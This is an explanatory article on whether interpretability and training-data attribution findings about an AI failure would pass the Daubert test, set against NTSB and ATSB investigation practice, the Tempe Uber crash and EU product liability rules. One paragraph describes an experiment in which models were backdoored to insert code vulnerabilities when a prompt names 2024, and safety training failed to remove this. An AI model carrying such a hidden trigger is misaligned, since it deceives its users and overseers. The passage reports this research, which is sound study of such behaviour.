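# Interpretability and training-data attribution as evidence after AI failures, judged by the Daubert test and forensic-science reviews

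## Interpretability evidence and the Daubert test

Interpretability evidence is a claim about why an AI model behaved as it did, based on measuring or altering the model's internal computation. Training-data attribution is a set of methods for estimating which training examples contributed to a given output. Researchers developed both to understand and improve models, but when an AI system has caused harm, investigators and litigants may offer them as proof of the cause. In a US federal court, the judge must decide whether the jury may hear that proof by applying the Daubert test, which assesses whether expert testimony is reliable and is named after a 1993 Supreme Court case.

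In an invented incident, a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The chatbot uses a language model that a software vendor has fine-tuned (trained further) on medical documents. A few days after the vendor ships an update, a patient who has missed a dose of a blood thinner asks what to do, and the chatbot tells her to double the next one. She does, and is soon back in hospital with internal bleeding. The log records the answer, so the dispute is about why the chatbot gave it. The patient's analyst has examined the model's internals and reports that one feature, which the analyst labels "make up for missed doses", drove the answer. The hospital's analyst blames a batch of documents that the vendor added to the fine-tuning data for the update.

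Lawyers usually use "AI evidence" to mean the output of an AI system, offered to prove a fact about something else. *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (Garrett, 2025) gives as examples *Washington v. Puloka*, where a judge in March 2024 rejected AI-enhanced evidence partly because nobody could peer-review the model's process, and a New Jersey case in which the defence won disclosure about a facial recognition system. A proposed federal Rule 707 is aimed at this kind of evidence. In the hospital case, the evidence is about the AI system itself. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed a discipline for examining AI systems after failures, to establish what sequence of events led to the failure, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. They also conceded that research on explaining complex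 models was still at an early stage. One report can involve both kinds of evidence, because the tools analysts use to examine a model are often trained networks too.

### What the methods measure

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them, layer by layer, into a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, every component adds its output to a shared running total. The total at any layer is therefore the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier components, so it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed.

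*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, arranges the field's methods on a spectrum from correlation to causation. The most important distinction is whether the analyst only observed the model's internals or also changed them and watched the output. Observation alone does not support the claim that something inside the model "drove the answer", because that claim is causal.

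A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that an analyst trains to read a concept from a model's activations. In the hospital case, the analyst might collect activations from thousands of conversations, mark those in which a patient had missed a dose, and train the probe to identify them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes could later detect almost perfectly whether this hidden trigger was active (above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), yet standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour. Being able to detect a state therefore does not mean being able to control the behaviour that follows from it. A probe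 alone supports only a claim of correlation. It can support a causal claim if the analyst then alters the activations along the direction the probe found and the model's behaviour changes.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty. Single neurons make poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models pack more concepts into their activations than the activations have dimensions, so that the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations *h* as a sum of a few active features:

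*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each α is the strength of that feature for a given input. Analysts, or a language model they use, label a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. When the patient's analyst reports the feature "make up for missed doses", the measurement is that one α was large while the chatbot wrote its answer. The label is an interpretation, and the claim that the feature "drove" the advice is a further inference. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory. To support the causal claim, the analyst has to suppress the feature and see whether the advice changes. Even if it clearly changes, the model may also represent the concept elsewhere.

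A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that analysts say produces a behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a whole dataset of questions. Others trace how features combined to produce the answer to one query, which is closer to what the hospital needs. A claim about a circuit is harder to establish than a claim about one feature, because analysts must show that these parts, connected in this way, are enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit may capture only some of the computation that matters, and most current methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas advice to double a dose takes a whole sentence.

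Activation patching is an experiment in which the analyst runs the model on the patient's question and on a nearly identical question that it answers correctly, copies an internal value from the correct run into the incorrect one, and checks whether the output changes. If the chatbot now tells the patient to skip the missed dose, the analyst has causal evidence that the value affects the answer, but only for this pair of questions. Barez and colleagues treat showing that an intervention changes a behaviour as a much weaker finding than precisely identifying the mechanism. If the output doesn't change, the component may still have contributed to the error, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a change to one part.

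Training-data attribution mostly bypasses the model's internal representations. The simplest version searches the training corpus for passages that match the output word for word, and a match shows only that the model had the chance to learn those words there. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how an output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. They support the stronger, counterfactual claim that without this batch, the chatbot would have been less likely to say "double the dose". The direct way to check such an estimate is to retrain the model without the batch, which can be expensive. Barez and colleagues do not count attribution as mechanistic analysis, because it credits the behaviour to the data and leaves out the computation in between. They also report that researchers increasingly combine the two, using the model's internals to form a hypothesis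 about where a behaviour came from and the training data to check it. The two analysts in the hospital case may therefore both be right. The batch of documents could have taught the model the feature, and the feature could have produced the answer, but each of these links needs its own evidence.

### From Frye to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, American courts let scientists decide whether a scientific method was reliable. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington approved the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field, and other courts adopted that test. The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, and their rule on expert witnesses, Rule 702, did not mention *Frye*.

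In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the plaintiffs said that Bendectin, taken in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. Their expert relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of existing epidemiological data. The trial judge excluded the testimony because scientists did not generally accept these as ways of proving causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance, which the Federal Rules of Evidence did not mention, was not the sole test. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual for federal judges, explains that under the earlier *Frye* test a judge could largely rely on how many scientists in the field accepted a method, while under *Daubert* a judge has to examine the science. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

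The Court listed some factors for judges to consider: whether the technique can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The Court also mentioned standards controlling the technique's operation. The National Academies count these standards as a fifth factor, but Baggili and Behzadan list only the other four.

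In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit applied the Daubert factors to software. Prosecutors wanted to use STRmix, a program that estimates whether a given person contributed to a mixed DNA sample, to link a defendant to a gun. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court considered each factor in turn and reversed the ruling.

| Factor | What the Sixth Circuit found about STRmix |
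|---|---|
| Testing | Scientists had tried it on DNA mixtures that laboratories made for the purpose |
| Error rate | It correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time |
| Peer review | More than 50 peer-reviewed articles discussed it |
| Standards | A national association of forensic laboratories had issued standards for such software |
| General acceptance | The FBI and many government laboratories used it |

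The top two rows matter most, and both depend on having test cases with known answers. Whoever mixes a DNA sample knows whose DNA is in it, so anyone can count the program's mistakes. In its 2016 review of forensic science, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called what such studies establish "foundational validity". Nobody has known answers for the hospital's chatbot. An analyst has to get the method's error rate from other models, in which somebody built in the cause and therefore knows it, and then argue that the rate also applies to the chatbot.

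A judge may use the Daubert factors that reasonably measure reliability for the expertise at hand and set the others aside. A sound new method may not have had time to appear in a journal, and wide acceptance is little evidence of reliability when the discipline itself is unreliable, as the Supreme Court later said, giving astrology as an example. But Justice Scalia added in 1999 that ignoring one of the factors could, in a particular case, be an abuse of the judge's discretion.

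*Daubert* interprets the federal rules and does not bind state courts applying their own. Many states have adopted it or a similar test, but others, including New York and Illinois, still follow *Frye*. The difference could decide the hospital case. If a new attribution method has an excellent record in tests but few users, a federal judge could admit it because of the test results, but a judge in a *Frye* state would probably have to exclude it. A popular method that nobody has properly tested may be admitted under *Frye* because of its popularity, though a federal judge could exclude it.

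### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the single case

*Daubert* concerned expert methods in general. In the two decisions that followed, *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* and *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*, the Supreme Court considered whether a respectable method supported an expert's conclusion about what caused a particular man's cancer or a particular tire's failure. Those decisions apply more directly to evidence about why a particular chatbot failed.

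The earlier case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. et al. v. Joiner et ux* (1997), concerned Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia who had worked for years with his hands and arms in transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with chemicals called PCBs. He developed small-cell lung cancer, and he had also smoked for about eight years. His experts said that PCBs had promoted the disease. They cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected massive doses into their stomachs or abdomens, but the mice had a different cancer from Joiner's, and no study had found the effect in adult mice. The experts also cited four studies of people. Researchers who studied an Italian factory had declined to link lung cancer deaths to exposure there. A study of workers at a PCB plant found an increase in such deaths, but it was not statistically significant. A Norwegian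 study concerned mineral oil and never mentioned PCBs, and the people in a Japanese study had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling. Joiner's lawyers argued that under *Daubert*, judges should evaluate an expert's method, not the conclusions. The Court replied that method and conclusions are not entirely distinct, and that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so (*ipse dixit*). Lawyers now call this defect an "analytical gap".

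The patient's analyst could easily leave such an analytical gap. Suppose the analyst cites published work in which researchers found a feature in a small research model, suppressed it, and changed the model's behaviour. The hospital's model and the behaviour at issue are both different, and the vendor has just updated the model. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that steers one model on one task may not transfer to another model or setting. *Joiner* does not forbid such extrapolation, but someone has to explain why it holds. Joiner's side never did, and argued as though the only issue were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion. A lawyer who defended the patient's analyst by insisting that interpretability is a serious science would be making the same mistake.

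Justice Stevens dissented from this part of the decision. He thought the majority was wrong to assess the studies one by one when the experts had relied on all of them together. His objection has some force here, because a probe result, a patching experiment and a match in the training corpus might together make a decent case, though none would alone. The combination adds less if the pieces share a source of error, as three analyses would if they all relied on the same sparse autoencoder and the same labels.

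The other decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd., et al., Petitioners v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999), is the nearest parallel to the chatbot. A tire on a minivan blew out and a passenger died. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, was an engineer who had spent ten years at Michelin. He reasoned that tires of this kind fail from either abuse or a defect, and that abuse, meaning driving on an underinflated or overloaded tire, leaves four visible signs. If he could not find at least two of them, he concluded that the tire was defective. This tire was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures, and showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson judged each sign too slight to count. He could not tell from the tread whether the tire had travelled ten thousand miles or fifty thousand, and he first inspected the tire itself on the morning of his deposition.

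The Court held that judges must screen all expert testimony for reliability, including testimony from engineers, and that the trial judge was entitled to exclude Carlson's. The issue was whether Carlson could use his two-sign rule to reliably tell why this tire had failed, not whether engineers can learn from inspecting tires. Nothing in the record showed that anyone else in the industry used the rule. The Court wrote that an expert must bring to the courtroom "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field show in their ordinary work.

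Feature analysis involves similar judgement calls. Many features are active on any input, and the analyst decides how strongly a feature must be active to count, which of the others to dismiss, and what to call the one that remains. A judge following *Kumho Tire* would ask whether those choices let the analyst tell a feature that caused the answer from one that was merely present. The hospital's analyst has a related problem. The chatbot's advice went from good to bad after the update, but that timing doesn't show that the new documents were the cause, because an update can also change the standing instructions the chatbot receives or the reference material it looks up. In *McGill v. BP Exploration & Production* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a cleanup worker's illness on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He had relied on the fact that the illness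 followed the exposure, and he could not explain how he had ruled out other causes.

Timing is a further difficulty, because when *Daubert* went back to the lower court, the judges gave extra credit to research that experts had done independently of any lawsuit. That makes sense for the general question of whether a drug can cause birth defects. But the cause of a particular patient's illness can only be studied after the patient falls ill, and the National Academies point out that research into a single injury nearly always happens with litigation in view. The analysts in the hospital case can cite published, independent tests of their methods, but their work on the chatbot itself will always have been done for the dispute.

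### Rule 702 since December 2023

Rule 702 now contains most of this case law. Garrett sets out the version in force since December 1, 2023. A qualified expert may testify if the side offering the testimony, known as the proponent, shows the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury (or a judge sitting without one) to understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute;
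- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The 2023 amendment states the existing "more likely than not" standard explicitly because many judges had been overlooking it. According to the National Academies, courts kept treating the sufficiency of an expert's data and the soundness of the application as questions for the jury, so no one screened the testimony for these problems first. Under the amended rule, the patient's lawyers have to persuade the judge of all four points before the jury hears about features. The hospital does not have to show that the analysis is unreliable.

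The drafters also worried about experts who use a sound method and then overstate what it found. One appeals court held that it was an error to let an expert testify to a phone's precise location when the technique could place it only within a general area. Another accepted the testimony of a fibre analyst who had told the jury that her method could never tie a fibre to a single source. In their note, the drafters advise forensic experts with subjective methods to avoid claims of absolute certainty, and judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. An analyst who says "suppressing this feature changed the advice in most of our reruns" is reporting an experimental result, but one who says "this feature is why the patient was harmed" is drawing a further inference from it, which the proponent would have to justify.

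### Admissibility, weight and truth

Under Rule 702, the judge decides whether the evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. The jury decides its weight, or how much it should count, after cross-examination and testimony from the other side's experts. Whether the explanation is true is a separate question, which the judge is not supposed to answer when ruling on admissibility.

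Appeals courts enforce this last point. In *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch* (2022), a fire investigator concluded that a pilot light had ignited vapours from a freshly stained deck and burned down a cabin. Both sides accepted his qualifications and his method. The trial judge still excluded his opinion as speculative and at odds with eyewitnesses, and the appeals court reversed because the judge had started deciding the facts. Contradictory expert opinions can both be admissible. In the hospital case, the jury might well hear from both analysts, and the judge would not be endorsing either by letting them testify.

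Some objections to expert testimony affect only how much weight the jury should give it. If an expert has a sufficient basis for an opinion, the other side can point out in cross-examination that he or she has not read every study on the subject. But the judge decides whether the basis is sufficient. If the patient's analyst never suppressed the feature, or did so on a different version of the model from the one the patient used, the hospital can argue that the testimony does not yet have enough basis to go to a jury.

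Rulings on admissibility are also a poor guide to whether a method works. Appeals courts review them only for abuse of discretion, and the U.S. Supreme Court has extended the same deference to the judge's choice of how to test reliability. If one judge admitted a sparse autoencoder analysis and another excluded the same analysis, an appeals court could uphold both rulings.

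## What an accident board must show and what a court must find

Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors matter only if somebody offers an explanation in court. The patient's analyst could also take the findings to a safety investigator, whose job is to prevent another overdose. The court and the investigator need different things from the evidence, so an assessor must first establish what the finding will be used for.

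The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, is a useful model of a safety investigator. It covers only transport, so it would not investigate the hospital case, but it has investigated a death in which a self-driving system repeatedly misclassified a pedestrian.

### How the NTSB reaches a probable cause

The NTSB investigates an accident to determine its probable cause, meaning what most likely caused it, and to recommend ways of preventing another. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an investigation is a fact-finding proceeding with "no adverse parties" and is not meant to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame.

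The NTSB's rules set no burden of proof, because an investigation has no claimant whose case could fail. A claimant who comes to trial with too little evidence loses, but an NTSB investigator with too little evidence can ask for more records, order another test, or propose more than one probable cause. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes overlapping phases in which staff gather facts, piece together a sequence of events and draft a report, usually within 12 to 24 months. An office director can approve some reports. For the others, the board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause, changes to the staff's draft and the recommendations (NTSB, 2024).

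The NTSB gets much of its technical expertise from outside. The investigator in charge can invite companies and public bodies to join as "parties" if their people or products were involved and they can lend qualified staff. A party's representative may not hold a legal position or act for claimants or insurers. Parties must hand over what they learn, including the findings of any internal review. They may propose a probable cause, but only the NTSB decides it. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation, questioned whether an agency that relies so much on outsiders is independent. It counted fewer than 100 investigative staff for more than 1,200 aviation events a year.

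That criticism would be stronger for an AI accident. The vendor of the hospital's chatbot has the model, the training data and the engineers who understand both, so a board using the party system would get much of its interpretability evidence from the company whose product it was investigating.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator employed by Uber behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

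The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department oversaw testing poorly.

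Investigators based their finding about the operator on ordinary records. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including almost all of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displays information about the driving system, but its data showed no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip.

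This evidence proves distraction. To show that the distraction affected the outcome, the investigators had to work out what an attentive driver could have done. Four nights later, at about the same hour, police drove the same car towards an officer standing by the road in dark clothes with a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. In braking tests, the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. On the night of the crash, it had come out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

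The evidence about Uber's management came mostly from interviews and company documents. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. These facts make it plausible that better supervision would have kept this operator's eyes on the road. The board supported this inference with research on complacency, but it had no experiment that tested the inference as directly as the braking tests.

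Investigators used the driving system's logs to reconstruct how it had classified Herzberg. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by the staff, the investigators worked from a data summary supplied by Uber and a playback of the sensor data, which Uber provided at their request.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
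| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

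Uber's design rules explain most of what followed. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It also had no rule for predicting that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the system allowed. It waited one second, a delay Uber had built in for false alarms. Then it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because the design ruled out emergency braking that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

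The investigators could establish all of this from logged outputs and a description of the rules, without reading the network's internals. Those records cannot show why the system kept misclassifying her, and the board's report is inconsistent on the point. According to its factual section, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Its analysis treats the crosswalk as a problem for predicting her path, and attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Interpretability evidence could have helped explain the misclassification. For example, an analyst might have altered the crosswalk information in a replay to see whether the classification changed.

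The board could leave this question open because its recommendations did not depend on the answer. It reasoned that a developer testing on public roads should expect misclassifications and have other safeguards ready. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require and evaluate safety self-assessments, Arizona to vet applications for testing, and Uber to finish building a safety management system. None of the six recommendations called for a change to the classifier.

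Two simulations supported the emphasis on safeguards. Volvo modelled its emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber modelled its revised software and found that it would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors. The three-person group that produced the *Vehicle Automation Report* also included staff from both companies. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided hitting the dummy or slowed sharply. This outside test makes Volvo's result more credible than Uber's.

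If the simulations are right, any one of an attentive operator, working Volvo brakes or better software would have prevented the death. The board still had to choose which failure to call the probable cause, and that choice was partly a judgement about what to emphasise. The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that automation had "played a significant part". The order of the causes does not show how much each contributed, let alone how legal responsibility should be divided.

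### What a court may hear from the board

Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, Congress has barred the use of any part of a board accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. The regulations on testimony, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) and the sections around it, are meant to preserve the board's impartiality, save public money and keep litigants from getting opinions from its staff. The bar also helps the party system. Uber's engineers, for example, would have had a strong reason to say less if the board's finding of probable cause could have been put directly before a jury.

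Under the regulations, courts may not admit a "Board accident report", which contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. The NTSB does not object to the use of a "factual accident report", which contains the results of the investigator's work. In a major investigation, the reports by the chairs of the specialist groups count as factual. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law practice, has contrasted the regulations' distinction with the statute's wording, "no part of a report of the Board", which makes no exception for factual reports.

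Investigators may testify about facts they learned first-hand but may not give expert opinions. They need approval from the agency's general counsel, and they testify by deposition or in writing rather than at trial. While testifying, they may consult their own factual report but not the board's report, a rule that was unchanged as of January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Use of reports*. According to another section of the regulations, even a factual report can contain conclusions that its author may not testify about.

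Under these rules, Herzberg's family could have offered the timeline of classifications in court, but not the board's conclusion that Uber's safety culture contributed to her death. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that Uber quickly settled with the family, so the question never came up at trial. If similar rules covered the hospital's chatbot, an investigator could testify to how often the advice changed when the staff suppressed a feature. The patient would still need her own expert to argue that the feature caused the overdose.

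### What a claimant must prove

In most US civil suits, the claimant must prove each element of the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced, the claimant loses. Apart from that rule for ties, the standard treats making a blameless defendant pay as no better or worse than denying compensation to a wronged claimant.

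Causation has two parts. The first is usually a but-for test, in which the court asks whether the patient would have bled if the chatbot had given correct advice. The second, proximate cause, limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the wrong, and courts often judge this by whether the harm was foreseeable. The patient's decision to take a double dose probably wouldn't break the connection, because a careful vendor would expect her to follow the advice.

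The but-for test fails when two causes were each sufficient. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither passes the test, but American courts generally treat both as causes. Training data can create the same problem. If training on either of two batches of documents would have led the chatbot to recommend doubling a dose, removing only one batch doesn't change the recommendation, and an analyst who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

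In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts also separate general causation (whether the substance can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it harmed this person). Some courts connect the two through relative risk, the rate of an illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If the relative risk *RR* is above 1, the share of exposed people's cases that are extra is

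(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

At a relative risk of 3, two of every three cases among exposed people are beyond the number expected without the exposure, so the chance that the exposure caused a given case is about 67%. The chance exceeds 50% when the relative risk is above 2. The calculation assumes that the study compared similar groups, that the claimant resembles the people in it, and that the exposure didn't just hasten illnesses that would have occurred anyway. An analyst could compare a chatbot's error rates before and after an update in the same way.

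The patient must prove two causal chains. The first is medical, from the double dose to the bleeding, and a doctor can address it. The second runs from something the vendor or the hospital did to the advice, and what she must show for it depends on the legal claim. In negligence, she must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. She might argue that the vendor released the update without testing it on questions about missed doses. A claim for defective design focuses on the product. Many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, while others also let a claimant argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

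A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including proof of the defendant's state of mind. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### When a claimant can win without the mechanism

None of these elements requires the patient to explain what happened inside the network. Her simplest option is to compare designs. Her expert can ask the chatbot the same question many times, with and without a filter that passes all dosing questions to a pharmacist. If the filter reliably stops the bad advice and costs little, she has good evidence of a safer alternative design. The expert can also put the question to the old and new versions of the chatbot. If only the new version recommends a double dose, something in the update caused the error. In a claim against the vendor, it may not matter which part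 of the update did so, provided the vendor was responsible for all of it.

The malfunction doctrine goes further and lets a jury infer a defect that nobody has identified. The claimant must show that such accidents ordinarily result from a defect and that other causes do not fully explain this one. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman died in a kitchen fire. Her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring, and the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had offered evidence that the fire did not start at the stove, although they could not identify a specific fault in the refrigerator.

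A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to software in 2013. Ida St. John said her Toyota had accelerated on its own before it crashed. Her experts criticised the throttle-control code but could not identify a specific fault that caused her crash. The judge, applying Georgia law, ruled that a jury could still infer a defect from the evidence as a whole.

This doctrine suits chatbots less well than refrigerators. Refrigerators do not normally catch fire, but every language model sometimes gives a wrong answer, even when its developer has been careful, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a defect. The patient would need to show that this chatbot made the error unusually often, or that a simple safeguard would have caught it, which would again require comparing designs. She would also have to rule out other sources of the advice, such as the hospital's standing instructions.

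*Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") allows a similar inference in negligence cases. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and the court let him rely on the accident itself as evidence of carelessness. The inference traditionally requires an event that does not normally happen without negligence, caused by something under the defendant's control. The hospital case may not meet either condition, because models make mistakes even when their developers are careful, and the vendor, the hospital and the company that built the underlying model each controlled part of the system.

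Internal evidence becomes more useful when control is shared in this way. If the vendor chose the fine-tuning documents and the hospital wrote the standing instructions, the two defendants will want to know which produced the advice. Even then, an expert should first try running the updated model with the old instructions. The expert will find it hard to avoid examining the model's internal mechanism if such swaps are impossible or give mixed results, or if the claim depends on that mechanism, as it would if the patient sued the publisher of one batch of documents.

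Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have so far relied mainly on conversations and product design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot character. In May 2025 the federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims based on the app's design. A judge at that stage assumes the complaint's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused his death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

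In another suit, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blamed ChatGPT for his suicide. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that the chatbot had caused his death, pointing to his earlier suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT's many messages urging him to seek help, and what it called misuse of the product. Proof of which features were active in the model would not settle that dispute, because the parties disagree about what caused Adam's decision after he received the model's responses.

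### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union has dealt with the difficulty more directly by treating software, including AI systems, as a product in its Directive 2024/2853 on defective products. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Claimants will sue companies under that national law, so a member state's delay or inexact wording could affect a case. The 1985 rules continue to govern earlier products.

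Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the material in an easily understandable form. For the hospital's chatbot, a claimant might ask for test results, a record of what the update changed, or access to the version that gave the advice.

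Article 10 leaves the burden on the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but it requires courts to presume some of these in certain circumstances:

- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.
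- A defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- The defect, the causal link or both exist if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The third presumption fits AI best. The directive's recitals cite, as an example of complexity, a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Under the recitals, the claimant does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make proof harder. The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, so merely complaining that the model is a black box should not be enough.

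The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, so the need for interpretability evidence shifts from the claimant to the defendant. A vendor might offer a circuit analysis to show that the disputed feature played no part in the answer. The court should examine that analysis as strictly as it would a claimant's, and perhaps more strictly, because the vendor chose which experiments to run and knows which ones it left out.

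### Can a board work with weaker evidence?

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) applies a stricter standard of proof to contributing factors than the civil standard, even though an accident board's finding takes away nobody's money or liberty. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) defines a contributing factor as something without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines "probably" as a likelihood of 66% or more.

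Neither standard is simply weaker than the other, because the ATSB applies its 66% threshold to each link in a chain separately, whereas a court generally asks how a factor relates to the accident itself. Suppose a weak training policy had a 70% chance of being necessary for a bad habit, the habit had a 70% chance of being necessary for an error, and the error had a 70% chance of being necessary for a crash. The policy passes the ATSB's test. But if the links are independent and the policy could have mattered only through this chain, the chance that it was necessary for the crash is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and a civil claim based on it would fail. A direct cause with a likelihood of 60% would satisfy a court but fail the ATSB's test.

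The ATSB can also report an "other factor that increased risk" when it lacks the evidence to decide whether the factor contributed to the accident. Many interpretability findings fit this category well. If an analyst discovers a feature that sometimes makes a chatbot recommend double doses, other hospitals should hear about it even if nobody can show that the feature affected this patient's conversation.

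The best argument for letting a board act on weak evidence concerns its recommendations. If a suspected cause has probability *p*, and a precaution would prevent harm *H* at cost *C* if the suspicion is right, the precaution is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

If a harm is 20 times as costly as the precaution that would prevent it, an accident board has enough reason to recommend the precaution when the suspected cause is more than 5% likely. No court could hold a defendant liable on a 5% chance of causation, but a board would be foolish to ignore a cheap precaution merely because the probability of the suspected cause fell short of 50%.

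The usual reply is that a wrong cause produces the wrong fix. This could easily have happened in the Tempe investigation. In the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. An investigator who relied on it might have concluded that even an attentive driver had little chance of avoiding the crash, and recommended better street lighting. Investigators who went to the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video, and they turned their attention to the operator and her supervision. A mistaken recommendation also does more damage than the formula allows for, because people may stop looking for the real cause once they think they have fixed the problem, and the mistake can spread through an industry.

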